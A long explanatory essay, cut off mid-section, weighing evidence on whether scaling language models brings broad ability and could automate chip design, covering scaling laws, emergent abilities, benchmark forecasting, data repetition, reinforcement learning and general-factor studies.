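# Scaling AI to broad ability and automated chip design: the evidence for and against

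## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means training models with more computing power and more data. Its advocates hold that a scaled-up model improves at many kinds of mental work together. A further claim builds on that one. Designing computer chips is mental work too, so in time the models should do it well enough to give their developers better chips, and better chips allow more scaling. Put end to end, the two claims make an argument in five steps:

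1. Training a model with more computing power and more data lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.
2. A model with lower loss does better at many different tasks at once.
3. Chip design is one of those tasks.
4. Better or faster chip design gives AI developers more computing power.
5. The extra computing power makes the next model better, that model improves chip design again, and the cycle repeats.

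Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Researchers have trained models of many sizes and recorded the loss, and they have scored models on many tasks and checked whether the scores rise together. Step 3 is empirical for the parts of chip design where people have tried today's models, but a forecast for the whole job at the leading edge. Step 4 has decades of precedent with human designers, but is a forecast when AI replaces them. Step 5 is also a forecast. Its first clause only applies step 1 again, but nobody has seen the cycle repeat often enough to know whether it speeds up or gradually stops.

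### Training a model and measuring it

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and developers count training data in tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.71 words per token, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper behind step 1. A model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a program feeds the model a great deal of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of that token. Nobody has to label the text or say what task the model should learn from it.

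Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model or to run a finished one. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so one pass through their 23 billion tokens would need about 2 × 10^20 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model that prompted Gwern Branwen (2020) to write *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1,500 times as many.

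Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at one tenth it is 2.3, and at one it is 0. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew, and that each doubling of the parameters lowered it by about 5 percent. The result held only when none of the three limited the others, and the researchers expected the curve to flatten eventually.

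Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement. The model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Branwen borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw text is a cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement is the cherry on top.

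Loss measures how well a model predicts, not how useful it is, so researchers also need benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare models. Benchmarks can still miss much of what a model can do. Branwen complained that no one would have expected the range of things GPT-3 could write from its scores on several standard language tests.

### Why scale might bring broad ability

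The belief that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods built on researchers' own knowledge is older than large language models. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew it from seventy years of AI research. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go some twenty years later. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

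Sutton picked these few cases to make a point, and most of the systems in them did one thing. They support the view that more compute improves results, but they are weak evidence that a single system gets better at everything together. Sutton ultimately attributes the pattern to the continued exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation, which he takes for granted. In the chip argument, AI itself would help to lower that cost.

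Branwen makes the claim about breadth. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token in internet text, yet given a few examples, it could do some arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Branwen called this kind of result the "blessings of scale", meaning that problems with simple neural networks disappear when developers make the networks very large and train them on a lot of varied data. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder idea that intelligence consists of simple learning units applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale.

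Branwen also proposed a mechanism, for which addition is the easiest example. A model can lower its loss a little by memorising common sums. But internet-scale text contains too many different sums to memorise, so past some point the most efficient way to predict the next digit is to add. The same pressure applies to any regularity in the text, so reducing the loss would produce many abilities. Branwen offered this as a suggestion about a heavily debated question, and left open which abilities a further drop in loss would produce.

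The mechanism works only if the regularities are in the data, which matters for step 3. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that work on chip technology often relies on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice, among people who do not work at AI companies. Developers will find this knowledge harder to collect than web pages. Reinforcement learning could make up for some of the missing text if someone can score the work.

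### How engineers make a chip

Programmers can compile, test and adjust their code repeatedly, but in chip design "decisions are irrevocable and validation is incomplete," according to Harvard Edge's *Week 11 Part 1* (2024), a primer for students who come from software. Engineers therefore do most of their checking before anything physical exists, using software called electronic design automation (EDA). *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process from initial idea to volume production into thirteen stages, many of which overlap.

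Chip design begins with a specification, which states the chip's purpose and sets targets for its performance, power draw, area and cost. In the architecture stage, engineers divide the chip into blocks, decide how much memory and bandwidth each block gets, and simulate the alternatives. Wong and colleagues report that AI has increasingly sped up this search, because software can score each candidate design automatically, as reinforcement learning requires.

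Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), code in a language such as SystemVerilog that specifies what the chip does in each clock cycle. Signals pass through logic gates between clock ticks, and small memory cells called registers capture the results at each tick. The slowest path between registers limits the clock speed. If a signal takes 0.2 nanoseconds to travel that path, the clock cannot run faster than 5 gigahertz. In most large designs, only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL is new in-house work, and the company reuses or licenses the rest.

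Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what the specification says. Engineers simulate the RTL, feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. For critical blocks they can use proof software that covers every possible input, though it runs out of capacity on designs that move a lot of data over wide connections. They also track which lines, states and scenarios the tests have reached. According to Wong and colleagues, 90 percent of the test cases go quickly, while the last 10 percent can take weeks of targeted test-writing and draw on a company's knowledge from earlier designs. Meanwhile, software teams run the RTL on arrays of FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that can imitate the design about 1,000 times faster than simulation, so that operating systems and drivers are well advanced before the chip arrives.

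Once verification meets its targets, the team freezes the RTL, and physical design turns it into an exact layout of transistors and wires. One program translates the code into logic gates from the factory's catalogue. Others place millions of those gates on the chip, connect them and distribute the clock signal. If a signal arrives too late, engineers may have to rework earlier stages. Tape-out is when the company sends the finished layout to the factory, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit onto silicon. Manufacturing the silicon wafers takes three to four months and thousands of steps.

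Testing comes last and usually finds problems. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens sells verification software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Wong and colleagues also write that the first version rarely goes into production. Each new version adds months to the schedule and may need another set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process.

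### What a leading-edge design costs

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives the usual figures for a leading-edge chip: 18 to 36 months and over $400 million, with verification taking more than half of the cost. It assumes a team of hundreds. The paper presents these numbers as common knowledge and cites no source. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at Verkor, a startup that builds an AI agent for chip design. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with software tools so that it can carry out a long task.

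Other estimates suggest that the total is only roughly right. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, as Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, but it assumed that the company develops everything from scratch. No chip is designed that way, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, and IBS's estimates have changed substantially before. Its figure for a 16- or 14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. A similar discount would bring its 2018 figure for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million down to around $280 million. Even so, the article accepts the headline numbers as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

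Verification's share depends on whether one counts hours or dollars. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the summary of the same survey of 604 engineers and managers, puts verification at roughly half of project time, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 percent of effort. In the IBS breakdown, however, verification accounts for $154 million of the $725 million, or about a fifth. Even without software, the biggest item at $314 million, verification would account for only 37 percent. "Over half" is therefore a fair description of verification's share of labour, but it is doubtful as a description of its share of cost.

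For the chip argument, labour and time matter more. Krishna and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a job that take as long as before limit the overall speedup. If verification takes half of a project's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would only halve the schedule.

### Help, replacement and acceleration

The idea that machines might design their successors goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. No one did, but several of his other guesses have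 held up well: a very large artificial neural network, massively parallel hardware, and teaching by positive and negative reinforcement. His argument does not establish that an explosion would follow, because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take years to do it, and the next improvement might be harder to find.

Davidson and colleagues divide Good's idea into separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips and better chips improve AI. This loop includes both chip design and research into better manufacturing processes, which is done by manufacturers such as TSMC and by ASML, which supplies their lithography machines. An AI that could do all the design work, from specification to tape-out, would therefore have automated only part of the loop.

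People who write about AI and chips often fail to distinguish between the claims that AI helps chip engineers, that it replaces them, and that AI progress accelerates as a result. The evidence that it helps is already good. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of survey participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, mostly to find the causes of bugs, write tests and analyse coverage. But only 9.0 percent described it as broadly integrated across their verification work, and the survey's definition of AI included older optimisation techniques. This help need not produce any extra compute. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and design productivity by about 20 percent, so engineers may need any productivity they gain from AI just to keep up with the growing complexity.

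Replacement requires an agent that carries a design through to a finished layout, including verification, without an engineer's help. EDA companies have begun to advertise parts of this. Burke (2026) reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that Synopsys presented what it called a fully autonomous verification agent at an industry conference in July 2026 and claimed that it reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster. That figure is a vendor's best case and covers only one stage of the work. Even if agents did replace design teams, the gain might not go to AI. Krishna and colleagues observe that many possible chips would sell in numbers too small to justify a dedicated design. Cheap automated design could therefore lead to thousands of niche products while the best AI chips improve at their old pace.

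Acceleration is an even stronger claim. Davidson and colleagues define it as each advance in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, taking less time than the one before. If AI cut the time needed for a new generation of AI chips from 24 months to 12, and every later generation also took 12 months and brought the same improvement, hardware would permanently improve twice as fast as before, but its progress would not accelerate. Acceleration would require the models trained on the new chips to shorten the next round to less than 12 months, and their successors to shorten it further, even as the easy improvements run out.

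## Experiments that train models at different sizes

The most direct test of step 1 is to train a set of models that differ only in size, data or compute, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. To check it, they fit it to small runs and see whether it predicts the loss of a larger run left out of the fit. Comparisons between commercial models are less clean because developers change the data, the architecture and the training method between releases.

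### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found a power law for each of parameters, data and compute, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount. When only the number of parameters N limited performance, loss was proportional to N^−0.076. The corresponding exponent was −0.095 for the number of tokens D and −0.050 for compute C, when compute was split well between model size and data. Using ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute.

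Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. As loss fell on the web text used for training, it also fell on books and Wikipedia, where it stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. This was early evidence that the improvement was broad, although only in predicting text.

Their advice to put most of any increase in compute into bigger models did not last. Under it, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and several larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should instead grow in equal proportion.

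Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. This rate should decline over the whole run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every length of training, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the curve bends slightly as models grow.

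The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is still the standard one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters (N), and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text (D). Compute limits both N and D, since training takes about C = 6ND operations. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

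Two models from DeepMind show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, for a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their result, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.08, but its data penalty is only 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. By the 6ND rule, Gopher took 5.0 × 10^23 operations to train and Chinchilla 5.9 × 10^23, so the smaller model has a lower loss for similar compute and is also much cheaper to run.

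Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants in the original Chinchilla formula were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. Its error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The Chinchilla team confirmed that one cause was averaging the errors instead of summing them, which made their fitting program stop too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

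Besiroglu and colleagues obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which puts the best ratio of training tokens to parameters back at about 20. With these constants, Gopher's loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97, a gap half as large as the published constants give. The correction also leaves less room for improvement, because Chinchilla's loss is now 0.16 above the floor, E, instead of 0.25.

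Many developers have since moved away from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and now deliberately train small models on far more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. The evidence for the formula has since improved. Marin, an open research project, registered a forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. This is stronger evidence than a curve drawn through finished runs, because nobody could adjust the formula to fit the result. However, the run took 10^23 operations, only a third of what GPT-3 used.

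Good forecasts also require a lot of tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training settings they tried at each size. They saw no law with 4 settings and could see one with 64, but it was accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, which helps to explain why so many published laws have been hard to reproduce. A scaling law describes the best-tuned model at each size, so a developer who tunes carelessly can use ten times the compute and gain much less than the law predicts.

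### What ten times the compute buys

The corrected formula makes it possible to put a number on diminishing returns. Starting from Chinchilla, suppose that a developer repeatedly multiplies compute by ten and splits the increase evenly between size and data:

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
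| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. For a small model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, the same formula predicts that tenfold compute lowers total loss by 12 percent, close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured. At Chinchilla's scale, it predicts a reduction of less than 3 percent. Kaplan and colleagues' simple power law has no floor, so it overestimates the improvement as models grow.

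Small improvements in loss can matter a great deal. Chinchilla's loss is only about 1 to 3 percent lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it scored 65.1 percent against 54.4. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. This is good evidence for step 2, though it comes from one pair of models. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, and its training text, four times as long as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test questions. Two of the four subjects in which it did worse were college mathematics and formal logic, which are closer to engineering than most of the other subjects.

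One reason for the mismatch is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Another is that errors compound. If a task has 100 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed in 37 percent of its attempts. At 99.5 percent, it will succeed in 61 percent. Chip design has many such chains of steps, so the last fraction of a percent in per-step accuracy could raise the success rate more than all the improvement before it. But this is an argument from arithmetic, and it assumes that lower loss makes each step more reliable.

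Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, gives an economic reason why progress can continue. The compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of work. A developer's cost for the next step depends on both the exponent and how efficiently real hardware and software do that work. The chip argument relies on the same point, since better chips would make it cheaper to move along the curve without changing the curve itself.

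### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Step 2 is harder to check because some skills do not improve as smoothly as loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

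Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without a major change to either. Flat scores over several orders of magnitude of scale had therefore been a poor guide to what more scale would do.

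Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3 percent. At 70 percent per digit it will score 17 percent, and at 90 percent it will score 59 percent. The score appears to jump even though the skill improves steadily. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their emergent tasks, the probability models gave to the correct answer rose well before the scores did. They did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, because some occur on multiple-choice questions, where partial credit is not an issue.

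Later work has produced evidence for both sides. Marin reports that in the Delphi models accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 operations while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Other researchers have found tasks on which the jump remains after a change of metric, and some have tied these jumps to particular levels of loss. Krajewski and colleagues, whose experiments come next, accept that both kinds of case exist. The dispute matters to the chip argument mainly because it shows how forecasts can go wrong. A model that fails every attempt at a hard design task may be close to succeeding or very far from it, and forecasters can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

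### Predicting scores from scale

By 2025 researchers were asking whether they could forecast scores on ordinary benchmarks at all. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments and plotted the scores against loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the rest, they jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

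Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that the trend in scores could depend on details of the set-up. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the results of the first group, which had offered fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second group's. On another test, the second group's models showed no trend, apparently because they covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 61 percent may therefore reflect poor measurement, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the share of skills that scale fails to improve. It does show that a falling loss does not guarantee better scores on a particular task.

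Apple researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, a simple formula fitted the accuracy Q:

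−log Q = A/C^α

The constants A and α differ from one benchmark to another. The curve is S-shaped, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again near a perfect score. When fitted to the smaller runs, the curve predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of two percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

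The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with the same recipe, chose popular benchmarks, and fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Under those conditions, forecasts work for models moderately larger than those used in the fit. The method cannot forecast performance on tasks that every small model fails, and those may be the most important tasks for chip design.

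van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of models that fail. They gave each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and varied the amount of help. Accuracy rose smoothly with the help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They could therefore fit one surface to both and read off the score with no help at all. Using only Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations, nearly all of which failed the unaided test, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times the compute to within 3 points of the true 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13. Across several model families and harder tests, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

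This is the best evidence so far that skills can build up before a benchmark can detect them. However, the average error of the forecasts from Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when van Adrichem and colleagues had only one training run at each size. The method also needs a correct written solution to every problem, and they tested it only on questions that a model answers in a single response. An agent works on a chip for far longer, though they suggest that the first part of a successful attempt could serve as a hint.

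*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts scores with a neural network instead of a simple formula. The network learns from the training histories of published models how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve. Scores on some of those tasks levelled off or fell with scale, and the network had the advantage of not having to assume continued improvement.

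### Training on the same text again

The formula treats every token as new. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one pass, or epoch, through their data, so their experiments could not show what happens when a developer runs short of text. This question is pressing because the last row of the table above calls for 44 trillion tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues published the first thorough study of training on repeated text in 2023. They found that a few passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes fell quickly. In a simple version of this idea, each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is three quarters, endless repetition is worth only four times the original data, so the loss would level off.

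*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss began to rise when the data was repeated too many times, both in general pretraining and in later training on a narrow subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) replaces the discount for repeated data with a penalty added to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions, and it is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. This counts against scaling on scarce data, because a larger model has more capacity to memorise repeated data.

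*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) measures the decline. In runs with 5 or 10 tokens per parameter, a repeated token was worth about 0.6 of a fresh one at four epochs and at most 0.1 at eight. With half a billion unique tokens, the best model across all compute budgets had 164 million parameters and went through the data about five times. Using more compute raised the loss. With three times as much unique text, the best model was about twice as large and went through the data six times. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also finds that bigger datasets can be repeated more times, though its theory covers a much simpler kind of model.

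These models are tiny by current standards, and the number of useful passes will depend on how the model is trained. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), networks that learn the forces between atoms went through their data 100 times, and adding altered copies of the examples restored the power law seen with fresh data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that late in training, several passes over a small set of long worked solutions could beat one pass over a larger set for the same compute. Chip companies have only small collections of expert work, so this result may suit them better than the pretraining results do.

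### Reinforcement learning and computation at answering time

Both Kaplan and Chinchilla are about pretraining. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning too, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was trained with more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as its predecessor, o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of how this compute affects performance. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), mostly on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

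They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91 percent of its possible gain at ten times C_mid, and using ten times more compute adds only 8 percentage points. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the results up to 100,000.

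The ceiling depended on the recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, and using a larger model also raised it. Some methods that looked best at low compute had lower ceilings and fell behind as compute increased. More reinforcement learning on a fixed model therefore runs into a limit. Developers can raise that limit, but the curve for one recipe does not show how far.

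Forecasts for reinforcement learning also do not reach as far as those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the ceiling becomes visible only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, and that before then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Both gave reliable forecasts for mathematics up to twice the compute, but their forecasts were more erratic for coding and planning, and chip design involves a good deal of both. How best to spend the compute is somewhat predictable, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings follow power laws.

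Developers can also use compute after training, by letting the model reason longer or try the same problem many times. Krajewski and colleagues tested repeated attempts on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed its tests. The gains from extra attempts followed a power law, and models with more training compute gained more from them. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that the constants of a scaling law change with the number of attempts, so a forecast based on one attempt can be misleading for a hundred.

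Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct one. HumanEval's tests run in moments, but verifying a chip design takes far longer and can still miss bugs. Trying a thousand designs is therefore much less useful than trying a thousand short programs.

### One recipe and a limited set of tasks

These experiments hold the training recipe fixed so that only scale varies. This is their strength, but also their main weakness, because the results are specific to that recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. But the loss, its floor and the scores on tasks all depend on the recipe. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve, and estimating how much past progress came from such shifts requires historical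 records.

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out that a smooth curve for a whole test set can hide kinds of text that improve at different rates. They trained 255 models to track how the gaps between kinds of text change with scale. RTL makes up a very small part of ordinary training text, so a model could get worse at it without any visible effect on the overall loss.

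The choice of data probably matters more for chip design than the choice of curve. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues builds on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This supports step 2 for the skills that the data can teach, which don't include the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers.

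Finally, researchers can fit curves only to tasks that have a test. The experiments described here tested models on exam questions, common-sense puzzles, mathematics problems and short programs. None of them required a model to choose a chip architecture, close the last gaps in verification or fix a signal that arrives too late. Within one family of models, scores on two unrelated tasks will rise together if scale improves both, so a shared rise is weak evidence that performance on a third, untested task will improve too.

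## Studies of how scores on different tasks move together

Training experiments compare models that share one recipe. To find out whether models from many developers also improve at everything together, researchers use published scores to check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. These studies need no training runs and can cover hundreds of models, but they give weaker evidence about causes because the models differ in much more than scale.

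### A method from psychology

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one kind of mental test tended to score well on others. He proposed that a single variable, g for general intelligence, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recounts that psychologists have since found the pattern in many populations but still disagree about what it means. Some think g is a real property of the brain, such as its processing speed, while others think it summarises test results without causing them. An objection almost as old as g is that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores on any two tests correlate because the tests share some of these abilities.

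Researchers who apply the method to AI first compute the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they show no such tendency. A rank correlation does the same for the order of the models instead of their scores. Factor analysis then looks for a few hidden variables that could produce these correlations. With one hidden variable, the score of model i on benchmark j, in standard deviations from the average, is

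z_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here g_i is the model's position on the factor, λ_j is the benchmark's loading, or how closely the benchmark follows the factor, and e_ij is everything specific to that model on that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the benchmark's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor accounts for. A factor that accounts for much of the variance in the whole table is called a general factor.

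Published percentages of variance explained are not strictly comparable because studies calculate them differently. Many use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most and so includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Others leave that specific variance out of the total. For example, if 12 benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first principal component accounts for 75 percent of the total variance. A single factor accounts for 73 percent of the total variance and all of the variance the benchmarks share.

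The strength of a general factor also doesn't indicate how able the models are. A group of models that fail most of the tests can have a strong general factor if the same models do least badly on all of them.

### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they took to represent comprehension, reasoning and plain next-token prediction, and concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". The logarithm of the number of parameters correlated with all three factors (0.70, 0.51 and 0.49 respectively). Instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse next-token prediction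 (−0.50). Loss on raw text can therefore be a poor way to compare models whose later training differed. The sample was very small for so many tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three factors fitted the data somewhat poorly.

Studies of larger samples found evidence of a single general factor. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported one that accounted for 85 percent of the variance on two public leaderboards, the larger covering 1,232 models. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 open models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Ilić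 and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities under the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

The choice of tests probably made the factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 used MMLU's exam questions, and none tested spatial skills. The tests were also long, and machines do not get tired or distracted, so little random error weakened the correlations. The factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so size accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in it. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

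The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale because it ignores the amount of data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used compute instead. Their 77 models came from 21 families, a family being a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes. On standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, the first principal component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three for about 97 percent. Within each family, a model's position S on the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

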